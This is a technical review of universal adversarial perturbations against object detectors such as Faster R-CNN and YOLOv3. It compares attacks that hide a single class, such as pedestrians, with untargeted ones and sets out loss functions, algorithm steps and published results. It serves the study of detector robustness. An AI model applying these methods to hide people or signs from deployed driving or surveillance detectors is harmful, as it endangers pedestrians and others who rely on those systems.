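# Universal perturbations that hide one object class from a detector, compared with untargeted ones

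## How detectors assign classes to boxes, and what a universal perturbation is

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and factory safety systems rely on detectors. Like image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, detectors can fail badly when someone changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Usually the attacker has to compute a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single noise pattern, computed in advance, that the attacker adds to every image. Most universal perturbations against detectors target every object the detector finds. A few target a single class, so that the detector misses people but still finds the cars beside them. How such a selective pattern could work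 depends on how the detector assigns classes, which varies between detectors.

### One street image, two detectors

Suppose a dashboard camera takes a picture of 1000 by 600 pixels that shows a woman at a crossing, two cars and a stop sign. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) described a detector that processes such a picture in two stages. Convolutional layers first reduce the picture to a grid of about 60 by 40 positions, each holding a list of numbers (features) that describe the surrounding patch. At every position, a small network evaluates nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes, for a total of roughly 20,000 anchors. For each anchor, the network outputs four numbers that shift and stretch the box towards a nearby object, and an objectness score, the probability that the box contains an object of any known class rather than background. The adjusted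 box with its score is called a proposal. Proposals do not yet distinguish the woman, the cars and the stop sign by class.

Many proposals cover the same car, so the detector has to thin them out. It measures the overlap of two boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Non-maximum suppression, the standard way of removing overlapping boxes, keeps the proposal with the highest score, deletes every other proposal whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats this on the rest. With a threshold of 0.7, Ren and colleagues were left with about 2,000 proposals and passed the top 300 to the second stage. The ranking affects accuracy. A test detector scored 55.1 on the usual accuracy measure (mAP, defined below) when they kept the top 100 proposals by objectness, but 44.6 when they drew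 100 at random. So if noise pushes the proposals around an object far enough down the list, the detector can drop the object before computing any class score for it.

Ren and colleagues took the second stage from *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). It pools the features inside each proposal into a small grid of fixed size, then uses the grid to compute a probability for each of the K classes, one for "background", and a separately refined box for each class. The probability of class k serves as the confidence that the box holds an object of that class. The detector then removes overlapping boxes a second time, now within each class separately, so a "person" box never deletes a "car" box. Finally, it drops any box whose confidence is below a threshold. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Teli and Oh, 2021) sets this threshold at 0.7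 in its attacks on a Faster R-CNN model, which target five road-related classes one at a time.

YOLOv3, by Redmon and Farhadi (2018), in *YOLOv3*, has no separate proposal stage. One pass through the network predicts boxes and classes together, over three grids of increasing fineness. Every grid cell yields three boxes, and with the 80 classes of the COCO dataset each box comes with 4 + 1 + 80 numbers: four for its position and size, one for objectness, and one for each class. For a picture scaled to 320 by 320 pixels this gives 6,300 boxes, and these candidates are YOLOv3's proposals in the broad sense of boxes that the detector scores before it reports anything. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, write out the remaining steps. The detector multiplies a box's objectness by its class probabilities, discards the box if the largest product falls below the confidence threshold, and removes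 overlaps among the survivors. The multiplication goes back to the original YOLO detector, where *You Only Look Once* (2015) justifies it as a conditional probability times the probability of its condition:

$$\Pr(\text{class}_i \mid \text{object})\cdot\Pr(\text{object})\cdot \mathrm{IoU}$$

The IoU factor is there because the original network's box confidence also estimates how well the box fits.

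Some newer detectors no longer use non-maximum suppression. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks still use it, but that their own model doesn't need it because part of the network is trained to output a single box per object. Detectors built on transformers, another network design, also do without it. Research on attacks has kept up with these changes unevenly. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) attributes the scarcity of comparative tests to unpublished code and incompatible software.

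### Shared and separate class scores

For an attack on one class, the difference between the two detectors that matters most is the last step from raw outputs to class scores. Faster R-CNN uses a softmax. Zhang and Li (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, give the formula: if the raw outputs for a box are $z_1,\dots,z_N$, the probability of class k is

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{z_i}}$$

With a softmax, the scores for the classes and "background" sum to 1, so one score can fall only if others rise. YOLOv3 instead passes each class's raw output $z_k$ through its own sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z_k})$. Redmon and Farhadi chose this because labels can overlap. For example, a box around a woman may need high scores for both "woman" and "person", which a softmax would rule out.

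In an invented example, the raw outputs for the woman's box are 4 for person, −1 for car and, in the softmax detector, 1 for background. YOLOv3's objectness for the box is 0.9.

| | Softmax: person / car / background | Separate scores × objectness: person / car |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.947 / 0.006 / 0.047 | 0.88 / 0.24 |
| Person output lowered from 4 to 0 | 0.245 / 0.090 / 0.665 | 0.45 / 0.24 |
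| Objectness lowered from 0.9 to 0.3 | does not enter this score | 0.29 / 0.08 |

At a threshold of 0.7, each of these changes hides the woman. In the softmax, the probability that "person" loses moves to the other classes, including background. If it goes to background, the box disappears. If enough of it goes to "car", a false car appears, so an attack on people also makes car detection less accurate. With separate scores, the person score can fall without changing the others. Lowering YOLOv3's objectness is less selective because it scales down every class score in the box. In Faster R-CNN, objectness only determines which proposals are kept and does not enter the final confidence.

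Objectness could still be useful for a selective attack. The score does not distinguish between classes, but the network computes it from the noise and the picture content together, so the same noise may well lower it more around people than around cars. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens. An attack method also cannot assume that a background probability exists, because not every detector outputs one. Teli and Oh dropped that term from the loss they had adopted for this reason.

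### Average precision

Researchers usually grade a detector by average precision (AP), which they compute for one class at a time. To get the AP for "person", they collect every box that the detector labels "person" across the test set and sort the boxes by confidence. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a real person reaches a set level, often 0.5, and no earlier box has been matched to that person. At each point in the list, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all real people found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. If the test set contains three people and the list runs correct, correct, wrong, correct, precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 3/4, and AP is about 0.92. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the curve, and COCO also averages over IoU levels from 0.5 to 0.95. Mean average precision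 (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes.

The mAP is a poor measure of one-class attacks because it averages AP over all classes. One version of Ren and colleagues' detector reached an mAP of 73.2 on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, which has twenty classes. Its AP was 84.7 for cars, 76.7 for people and 38.8 for potted plants. A perturbation that erased every person and left the other nineteen classes untouched would reduce the person AP from 76.7 to 0, but the mAP only from 73.2 to about 69.4. On COCO, which has 80 classes, the drop in mAP would generally be smaller.

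Redmon and Farhadi complain that AP for a single class depends only on the order of confidences within that class. If noise lowered every correct person score from around 0.9 to around 0.6 without changing the order, AP would stay the same, provided the evaluation keeps low-confidence boxes. But a detector with a threshold of 0.7 would report no people. Teli and Oh instead use the blind degree, which counts what the detector still finds above the threshold.

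### Perturbations, budgets and universality

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a network's output wrong. In a well-known example that Zhang and Li reproduce, a classifier labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% after faint noise is added. Most work on universal perturbations measures the size of the change by the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget is the upper limit on this norm. With a budget of 10 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, a red value of 120 can become anything from 110 to 130, and every pixel can change by the full 10 at once. Budgets look much smaller in papers that scale pixels from 0 to 1. For example, the 0.031 used by Chow and colleagues is about 8 on the larger scale.

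To find the noise, the attacker normally needs white-box access, which *Dual-Flow* (2025) defines as complete access to the model, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. For each pixel, a gradient gives the direction in which a small change would raise or lower a chosen score. Chow and colleagues describe their attack as training in reverse. It holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts the image in small steps, clipping the result back into the budget after each one. An attacker with black-box access, who can't see the model's internals, commonly computes the noise on a substitute model, hoping it also works on the target.

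Noise computed for one picture is image-specific, and the next picture requires the whole optimisation again. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether a single pattern v could serve for nearly all images. Writing $\hat{k}(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives to image x, and $\mu$ for the distribution of natural images, they required

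$$\|v\|_p\le\xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)\neq\hat{k}(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

Here $\xi$ is the budget and $1-\delta$ is the fooling rate, the share of images whose label must change. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one by one. Whenever the current v fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra noise that would move that image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds it to v, and projects the sum back into the budget. It stops once v reaches this fooling rate on the training set. With a budget of 10 and 10,000 training images, the resulting patterns changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images, depending on which of six classifiers they attacked.

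"Universal" is therefore a matter of degree. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that the strict term is "$(\delta,\xi)$-universal", because a pattern is universal only for a given fooling rate and budget. It also depends on the set of images. *Structured Universal Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection for Video Sequences* (Jacob, Shao and Kasneci, 2025) optimises one pattern over all the frames of a video clip, a much narrower set than all natural images.

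A fixed pattern is also weaker than noise computed for each image. Against one YOLOv3 model with a clean mAP of 83.43, Chow and colleagues' image-specific noise lowered the mAP to 0.31, while their universal noise, with the same perturbation budget, lowered it to 14.16. The universal pattern is much faster to apply, however. For a lighter YOLOv3 model, they spent eight hours computing it, but applying it to a picture took 0.00136 seconds, compared with 0.37 seconds for image-specific noise. They call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't need the model when applying the pattern, although computing the pattern required the model's gradients.

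### Which class, or which wrong answer

In this literature, "targeted" can describe either the error an attack tries to cause or the class it attacks. For classifiers, *Dual-Flow* calls an attack targeted if it forces the model to output a specified label, and untargeted if any incorrect label will do. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes detectors, uses the same definition. Chow and colleagues extend the term to kinds of error, so their "targeted" attacks make objects vanish, invent false ones or change labels. Their vanishing attack counts as targeted even though it removes all classes alike. Teli and Oh describe a targeted attack on each category, where "targeted" refers to the class being attacked. They compute the noise only from proposals that the detector assigns to that class, and they aim to remove its detections without substituting a particular wrong label.

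An attack that can hide an object from a detector may not be able to change the object's label. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) tested a printable patch on the hull of an uncrewed vessel, with white-box access to the camera's detector. The patch hid the vessel in 6 of 33 images for a small YOLO model and 8 of 35 for a large one, but no configuration made either model report a fishing or recreational boat instead. The counts are low, and a patch differs from noise added to the whole image, but the results show that hiding and relabelling should be named and measured separately. An attack with no chosen label can still produce some labels more often than others. In *Adversarial Tracking* (2026), a universal perturbation with a budget of 8 produced false detections that were mostly birds in YOLOv3 and mostly chairs in YOLOv4.

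The term *attacked class* avoids the ambiguity. It names the class whose detections the attacker wants to remove, whereas "target class" could just as well name the label the attacker wants to see. A class-specific perturbation damages the detections of the attacked class only; an untargeted one damages those of all classes without distinction. (*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) mentions "class-discriminative" universal perturbations, a related label from work on classifiers.)

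For a detector, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' second condition needs restating, since an image no longer has a single label. With an attacked class c and a confidence threshold $\theta$, it becomes

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mu}\big(\text{no box of class } c \text{ in } x+v \text{ scores above } \theta\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

This condition does not require the detector to keep finding cars. A pattern that removes every detection satisfies it for all classes at once, so an attacker trying to hide people might end up with a pattern that hides everything. Universal Dense Object Suppression, the algorithm that Teli and Oh adapted, is designed to produce such a pattern.

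A class-specific perturbation and an untargeted one have to be compared by their effects on the attacked class and on the other classes, because two noise patterns can look different and do the same thing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran their algorithm five times on the same classifier, changing only the order of the training images, and got five patterns that were nearly unrelated pixel by pixel. The normalised inner product of any two, which would be 1 for identical patterns, did not exceed 0.1. The questions are whether restricting the attack to one class gives a perturbation with different effects from an untargeted one and, if so, what the difference shows about how the detector recognises that class.

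## Untargeted universal perturbations against detectors

Researchers built untargeted universal perturbations for detectors before class-specific ones, and evaluating a one-class pattern requires knowing how well the untargeted kind works. Three untargeted methods published between 2019 and 2021 lower different scores inside the detector. In their basic form, they treat all classes the same.

### Universal Dense Object Suppression

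*Universal adversarial perturbations against object detection* (Li, Zhang and Huang, 2021) introduced an algorithm called Universal Dense Object Suppression (U-DOS). It resembles the loop that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used against classifiers, but its test of success is stricter because the detector must report no objects. Teli and Oh restate the algorithm as follows.

1. Take the next training image $I_i$ and add the current pattern $v$ to it.
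2. Find extra noise $v_i$ that removes the detections still present in $I_i+v$.
3. Add $v_i$ to $v$.
4. Bring the sum back within the budget, then return to step 1.

Step 2 is an optimisation of its own. The extra noise starts at zero, and gradient descent adjusts it to minimise a loss. In Teli and Oh's simplified version, the loss is

$$\sum_{r} P_{obj}(r \mid I_i+v+v_i)\;+\;\|v+v_i\|$$

The sum runs over the detector's results r on the perturbed image, and $P_{obj}$ is the probability of the highest-scoring object class in each result. The second term keeps the pattern small. Taken literally, the formula slightly weakens the pattern with each update on an image where the detector already returns no results, because the sum is empty and only the second term remains.

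The original loss also included a term that raised the probability of "background". How much this term adds depends on the box. In a softmax, the derivative of the probability $p_k$ with respect to another class's raw output $z_j$ is $-p_k p_j$, so lowering $p_k$ by gradient descent pushes every other raw output up in proportion to its current probability. In the invented example above, the woman's box had a probability of 0.047 for background and 0.006 for car, so the background output gets more than seven times the upward push of the car output, and the box tends towards background even without the extra term. For a pickup truck whose second most likely class is "car", most of the push would go to "car" instead. These are only tendencies, because any noise that moves one raw output also disturbs the others.

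When an untargeted attack changes a box's label from "truck" to "car", the object is still detected. "Car" is now the highest-scoring class in that box, so the same loss starts to lower its score. An attacker who wants to hide only trucks could stop there, leaving a false car detection.

The budget in step 4 forces a compromise between images. Say the budget is 10 and the pattern adds 7 to one pixel. The update for the next image adds 5, which makes 12, and the algorithm cuts this back to 10. The update for the image after that subtracts 6, which leaves 4. The detector may now find objects again in the earlier images, so the algorithm has to revisit them.

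Frequent classes influence this compromise more, because every detection enters the sum in the same way, regardless of class. Teli and Oh count 64,115 training samples for "person" in COCO and 1,734 for "stop sign", a ratio of about 37 to 1. If an untargeted pattern trained on COCO hid people better than stop signs, this might be because people are easier to hide or because they appear more often in the training data. Computing a separate pattern for each class removes the competition between classes, although the number of training images per class can still differ.

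Li and colleagues scored their patterns with a metric they proposed, the blind degree, so their results can't be converted into a drop in mAP. Jacob and colleagues cite the work as empirical proof that a fixed pattern can make a detector fail on most of the images it is added to.

### TOG-universal and the cost of a fixed pattern

Chow and colleagues use nearly the same loop in TOG-universal, but their loss comes directly from the training of YOLOv3. The training loss has four parts: the first raises objectness where there is an object, the second lowers it everywhere else, and the others correct the boxes and the class probabilities. To make objects vanish, Chow and colleagues run this loss with an empty list of true objects. Every part except the second applies only to boxes responsible for a true object, so those parts become zero and the loss reduces to

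$$\mathcal{L}^*=-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{S}\log(1-\hat{C}_i)$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness of candidate box i, S is the number of candidates and $\lambda$ is a constant. The class probabilities have dropped out of the formula, so the attack hides a person and a stop sign by the same route. The gradient of each term with respect to the raw objectness output is $\hat{C}_i$ itself, which means that a box at 0.9 counts ninety times as much as a box at 0.01. The attack therefore works hardest on the boxes in which the detector is most confident, whatever they contain.

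Chow and colleagues trained each pattern on 12,800 images for up to 50 passes, with a budget of 0.031 on the 0 to 1 scale. They tested the patterns on YOLOv3 with two feature networks (Darknet and the lighter MobileNet) and on SSD, another single-pass detector, at input sizes of 300 and 512 pixels. The image-specific column in the table gives the results of their vanishing attack, which has the same goal and budget.

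| Detector and dataset | Clean mAP | Universal | Image-specific | Share of clean mAP left by the universal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-Darknet, VOC | 83.43 | 14.16 | 0.31 | 17% |
| YOLOv3-MobileNet, VOC | 72.51 | 20.44 | 0.58 | 28% |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 31.80 | 5.58 | 41% |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 46.17 | 9.90 | 58% |
| YOLOv3-Darknet, COCO | 54.89 | 12.73 | 0.51 | 23% |

The most damaging of these patterns leaves about a sixth of the clean mAP, and the least damaging leaves more than half, so untargeted patterns fall well short of hiding everything in practice. A one-class pattern that fails to hide a third of the people may still hide more of them than an untargeted pattern does. The fair comparison is therefore with an untargeted pattern's results on people, with the same detector and budget.

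Chow and colleagues attribute the gap between the two attacks to a lack of fine-tuning, since the universal attack doesn't adjust its pattern to each image. An image-specific attack only has to suppress the objects in one image. It takes ten steps of 0.008, and four of them are enough to move a pixel from no change to the limit of the budget. A universal pattern has to work on objects of any size, anywhere in images the attacker has never seen. If the update from one training image brightens a pixel and the update from the next darkens it, the two cancel. Presumably only the changes that help on many images remain after training.

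This doesn't fully account for SSD512. The image-specific vanishing attack also does worse on that detector, leaving an mAP of 9.90. But when Chow and colleagues used the same budget to give each object its least likely label, the mAP fell to 0.77. SSD512 is therefore vulnerable at this budget, but vanishing is a less effective goal against it than mislabeling. TOG-universal is a vanishing attack, so its mAP of 46.17 on SSD512 reflects both the use of one pattern for all images and the choice of a less effective goal. A universal pattern trained to mislabel objects might do more damage, but Chow and colleagues did not build one.

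They also plot the AP of every VOC class for YOLOv3-MobileNet and describe the damage as spread over all classes, which the mAP alone could not show.

### Attacking the proposals first

Teli and Oh credit U-DOS as the first to show that universal perturbations exist for detectors, but at least two other groups also have a claim to being first, based on publication dates. Chow and colleagues released the first version of their report in November 2019, and Wu, Huang and Gao (2019), in *G-UAP*, presented a universal attack at a conference that month.

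G-UAP attacks the region proposal network, the part of Faster R-CNN that computes objectness. The noise makes this network classify objects as background. The attacker doesn't need to choose a false label for each proposal or know how many objects the image contains. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) had already attacked the same network with image-specific noise, using one loss for the proposals' labels and another for their box shapes. They write that their attack degrades detectors "universally", meaning that many detectors share this component, not that one pattern works for all images.

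Lowering objectness has a less direct effect in Faster R-CNN than in YOLOv3, because in Faster R-CNN objectness only decides which proposals reach the second stage. If the noise lowered every objectness score by the same amount, the ranking would not change and the second stage would receive the same boxes. Ren and colleagues' test with random proposals suggests that most objects remain detectable even when the ranking is scrambled. To make the woman disappear at this stage, the noise has to make patches of road and sky score higher than she does. Alternatively, it can spoil the features that both stages use, so that the second stage also fails, even on a well-placed box.

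Wu and colleagues report that G-UAP lowers detection accuracy for three detectors on two datasets. A drop in final accuracy doesn't show which of these routes caused it, and the difference matters for selective attacks. If the noise only disrupts the ranking, an attacker might be able to push down the proposals around people and leave the features of a nearby car intact. If it damages the shared features, detection of the car is more likely to suffer too. In either case, an attacker who wants to hide only people must use the class from the second stage to choose which proposals to attack.

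### Video, tracking and newer detectors

Jacob and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to video from a fixed camera. They use one pattern per clip to attack Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object pixel by pixel. They penalise the pattern's nuclear norm instead of capping the change to each pixel. To compute this norm, they treat each colour channel as a matrix, split it into layers that are each the product of one vertical and one horizontal profile, and add up the layers' strengths. The penalty favours patterns with few layers, which look like broad structure in the background rather than speckle trailing behind moving objects.

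Their loss also does not depend on object class. They merge the outlines of all confidently detected objects into one mask that separates foreground from background. The loss rewards noise that makes the predicted outlines disagree with this mask, and another term is meant to lower the confidence of any box above the threshold.

They measure success by the number of boxes in the attacked clip divided by the number in the clean one. The ratio averaged 0.06 on seven scenes of surveillance footage of pedestrians (the PETS 2009 dataset) and 0.19 on fifteen webcam clips of a road junction in Coldwater, Michigan. The best of four existing low-rank attacks they ran for comparison reached 0.63 and 0.34. Even when they kept only the strongest layer in each colour channel, the ratios were 0.45 and 0.42, so a very simple pattern removed more than half the boxes.

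These ratios look better than TOG-universal's results, but the task is easier. The camera doesn't move, the background hardly changes, and the pattern only has to work on the clip from which Jacob and colleagues computed it. They acknowledge the static camera as a limitation. The ratio also counts both correct and incorrect boxes, so a detector that lost every real object but reported the same total number of boxes, all false, would score 1. One of the comparison attacks slightly increased the number of boxes on PETS 2009, for a ratio of 1.04.

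Some recent universal attacks deliberately produce false boxes. *Adversarial Tracking* tests such a pattern on YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 when they feed a tracker, software that links detections from one frame to the next. Its loss is the summed confidence of all the boxes divided by a measure of their size, and the attack increases this quotient, which yields many small, confident boxes. A pattern trained on one map of the CARLA driving simulator lowered tracking accuracy with both detectors, but generally less than noise computed frame by frame. Part of the explanation is that a driving system mainly tracks vehicles and can filter out false boxes of other classes, such as the birds and chairs mentioned earlier. The paper suggests that targeted objectives would make universal patterns more effective, which is a practical reason, separate from stealth, to attack specific classes.

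*TrackFlood* (2026) also aims for extra detections, to slow the tracker down. It covers the much newer detectors YOLOv10 and YOLO26, which do not use non-maximum suppression, and RT-DETR, which uses a transformer. It computes a separate universal pattern for each detector by averaging gradients over small batches of frames from 17 driving sequences, then tests the frozen pattern on four sequences not used in training. This is a stricter test of universality than scoring a pattern on the clip it was trained on. *TrackFlood* describes the universal setting as more realistic but generally weaker than a separate attack on each frame.

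The older methods may not carry over to detection transformers. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) point out that these detectors lack a dense map of objectness scores and a suppression step, and that attacks such as TOG, which rely on those parts, are much less effective against them. Jayasundara and colleagues instead directly attack the transformer's attention weights, which determine how much each position in the picture draws on every other. With a budget of 8/255, practically the same as Chow and colleagues' 0.031, they lowered the mAP on COCO from 42.1 to 0.97 for one transformer (DETR-R50) and from 56.8 to 1.44 for a stronger one (DINO-Swin-L). The strongest earlier attack left DINO-Swin-L at 7.3. The loss in *Corrupting Attention* contains no class or detection scores. It acts on all positions inside any confidently detected box, so in its present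 form, like TOG-universal, it does not distinguish between classes.

*Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) also reports high success rates against twelve detection transformers. But both attacks compute new noise for every image, which on YOLOv3 lowered mAP by nearly 14 points more than a fixed pattern did. The only fixed pattern for a transformer among these recent tests is *TrackFlood*'s, which adds boxes instead of removing them. The measured baseline for hiding objects with one pattern therefore still comes from convolutional detectors such as YOLOv3, SSD and Faster R-CNN.

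## Building the attack from one class's proposals

Teli and Oh turn the untargeted U-DOS attack into an attack on one class by changing which of the detector's results count towards the loss. The rest of the loop stays the same. The all-class loss sums the top-class probability $P_{obj}$ over all results and adds a penalty on the size of the noise. For the one-class attack, Teli and Oh give a description instead of a formula: they consider only the proposals that the detector classifies as the attacked class c. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of results on the perturbed image, $\hat{c}(r)$ the top class of result r and M the number of pixels, the loss becomes

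$$\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R},\;\hat{c}(r)=c}P_{obj}(r\mid I_i+v+v_i)\;+\;\frac{1}{M}\|v+v_i\|_1$$

The L1 norm in the second term adds up the absolute changes to all pixels. Without the division by M, this penalty would pull each pixel's noise towards zero with a gradient of 1, which would probably outweigh the gradient of the class scores. With the division, the pull is only 1/600,000 for a picture of 1000 by 600 pixels. The firm limit on the noise is the perturbation budget, which Teli and Oh set at 10.

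The selection relies on the detector's own labels, which can be wrong. A shop-window mannequin labelled "person" enters the sum, while a real person labelled "truck" is left out. The selection also changes during the attack, because the detector relabels the perturbed image at every step. If the detector finds no "person" in an image, the sum is empty and only the penalty remains. Teli and Oh avoid starting with such images by keeping only those in which the detector finds at least one object of the attacked class before the attack. They use at most 500 images and go through them 250 times.

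### An example with three proposals

Suppose a softmax detector recognizes only people and bicycles, and scores three proposals in a street image. Proposal A surrounds a pedestrian, B a man pushing a pram, and C a parked bicycle. The pram's wheels give B a high bicycle score.

| Proposal | Person | Bicycle | Background | Adds to all-class loss | Adds to person-only loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
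| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | none |
| B after the attack | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.75 | none |

Without the norm penalty, the all-class loss on the clean picture is 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.90 = 2.25, and the person-only loss is 0.80 + 0.55 = 1.35. C has no influence on the person-only attack, but the attack can still lower C's score, because the noise also covers the parked bicycle and the person-only loss doesn't include C. Some other attacks add a preservation term to protect the other classes. They include *The Translucent Patch* (2020), a printed sheet for the camera lens that hides one class from a detector, and *CD-UAP* (2020), a universal perturbation for classifiers.

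If the noise moves B to the scores in the last row, the person-only loss falls from 1.35 to 0.80, because B no longer has the label "person" and drops out of the sum. The all-class loss rises from 2.25 to 2.45, so the change helps the person-only attack but hinders the all-class one. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector did not report B on the clean picture, since B's score of 0.55 was too low. It now reports a bicycle where there is none.

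The attack can relabel an object, so that its box stays but the class changes, or make it vanish, so that the box's scores fall below the threshold for every class. Both remove a "person" detection, so counting only those detections doesn't distinguish the two outcomes. Their consequences may be very different. A car that brakes for any obstacle might still stop for a man its detector reports as a bicycle, but not for one it doesn't report.

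The softmax makes relabelling the likely outcome for B. The first step of gradient descent on B's person probability lowers the person output in proportion to 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.248. It raises the bicycle output in proportion to 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.220 and the background output in proportion to 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.028, so the increase for "bicycle" is eight times that for "background". For A, the two increases are equal. Once "bicycle" overtakes "person" in B, at about 0.47 each, B leaves the sum and the loss stops acting on it, so the loss alone would not carry B as far as 0.75. But a large step could overshoot, and the noise the attack computes for other proposals and images also changes B.

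The same arithmetic gives a weak push on the people detected with the highest confidence. At a person probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, which is about 1/25 of the factor for B. The logarithm in Chow and colleagues' vanishing loss does the opposite, putting the most weight on the most confident boxes. The strength of either push at the pixels also depends on the rest of the network.

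Li and colleagues' original loss would also have pushed B towards "background", through a term that Teli and Oh dropped because not every detector outputs a background probability. If the term were kept, with the same weight as the person term, the first push on B would be 0.200 towards "bicycle" and 0.075 towards "background", so it would reduce the drift towards "bicycle" without stopping it. Dropping the term weakens a one-class attack more than an untargeted one, because the untargeted attack would go on to suppress the false bicycle.

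### Separate scores and shared objectness

In a detector with a separate score for each class, the noise could lower box B's person score from 0.55 to 0.20 and leave its bicycle score at 0.40. The box then disappears at any threshold above 0.4. At those thresholds, a false bicycle appears only if the noise raises the bicycle score, which doesn't improve the person-only loss. This can still happen by accident, since both scores depend on the same features.

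YOLOv3 complicates this by multiplying the class score p by an objectness score o. An attack on the product can lower either factor. With $z_o$ and $z_p$ for the raw outputs behind the two scores, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial(op)}{\partial z_o}=op(1-o),\qquad \frac{\partial(op)}{\partial z_p}=op(1-p)$$

The factor further from 1 gets the larger push. If objectness is 0.95 and the person score is 0.80, the push on the person output is four times as large as the push on the objectness output. If objectness is 0.70 and the person score is 0.95, the push on the objectness output is six times as large. In the second case, the attack lowers the scores of all classes in that box, so the box tends to disappear and is unlikely to be relabeled as a bicycle.

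*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) describes a pattern that hides people by lowering only the detector's objectness scores. During training, software pastes the pattern onto every person the detector finds, then updates it to minimise those scores. The attack is specific to people only because of where the pattern is placed. A universal perturbation covers the whole image, so its placement can't target one class, and its loss has to.

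### How hidden objects return

Lowering the scores of all current "person" proposals does not guarantee that the person stays hidden. The detector processes the perturbed image from the beginning and may produce new proposals, some of which it classifies correctly. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, met this problem when they developed Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an image-specific attack on Faster R-CNN. DAG assigns a false label to each proposal and minimises

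$$\sum_{n}\big[f_{l_n}(X+r,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(X+r,t_n)\big]$$

where X is the image, r the noise, $t_n$ a proposal, $l_n$ its correct class and $l'_n$ the false one. The function f gives the raw class outputs before the softmax. DAG draws the false labels at random for each image, with one false label per class. A proposal stays in the sum only as long as its top class is the correct one. The attack is therefore a relabelling attack by design, and it covers all classes.

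DAG chooses its proposals on the clean image and does not add any later, so Xie, Wang and colleagues start with many more. They raise the overlap threshold at which the region proposal network deletes neighbouring boxes from 0.70 to 0.90, which increases the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. At a threshold of 0.70, two boxes of the same size, 100 pixels wide and shifted only horizontally, can both survive only if they are offset by at least 18 pixels. At 0.90, an offset of 6 pixels is enough. A new box around the same person then almost always lies very close to one already attacked, and the misclassification tends to carry over to it.

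With the denser set of proposals, DAG lowered one Faster R-CNN model's mAP from 58.70 to 3.61 and another's from 69.14 to 5.92. Xie, Wang and colleagues found that a higher threshold led to a lower mAP, but the attack took more steps to converge.

The attack also depends on the rule for including proposals. DAG keeps a proposal if it overlaps a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and its score for that object's class is above 0.1. A fourth proposal in the street picture might score 0.35 for person, 0.45 for bicycle and 0.20 for background. The person-only loss would leave it out because its top class is "bicycle", but a small change could make "person" its top class. DAG's rule would include it among the proposals for the man with the pram if it overlapped him with an IoU above 0.1. A one-class attack could borrow DAG's score threshold and keep every proposal with a person score above 0.1,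 whatever its top class.

The same problem arises in CenterNet, an anchor-free detector. CenterNet produces a coarse heatmap for each class, in which high values mark the centres of objects, and draws a box around each centre. The heatmap pixels serve as proposals. In *Category-wise Attack*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2020) first tried to push every detected pixel into a wrong class. All of these pixels changed class, but CenterNet still found the objects. In some cases, it instead detected a neighbouring pixel that had been background, which produced nearly the same box. In others, new centres labelled "person" appeared in the upper and lower halves of a person. *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) adds that the mAP barely fell in either case.

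Almost all the pixels that took over had scores only slightly below the detector's reporting threshold. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors*, call them "runner-up pixels". The remedy is to attack every pixel that scores above a lower threshold, which is 0.1 in the 2020 version. Proposal B is a runner-up in this sense. The detector doesn't report it at a threshold of 0.7, so an attack on only the reported people would leave it out, and a small rise in its person score would make the detector report a person.

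Category-wise attacks group pixels by class but damage all classes, not just one. Liao and colleagues describe both versions of the attack as "non-target multi-class". The sparse version, which changes as few pixels as possible, picks the class with the highest total score, attacks its pixels, and repeats this until no class has pixels left to attack. The dense version computes a gradient for each class, divides it by its largest entry, and adds up the results. This scaling gives a class with one object in the image about the same weight as a class with twenty, so frequent classes dominate less.

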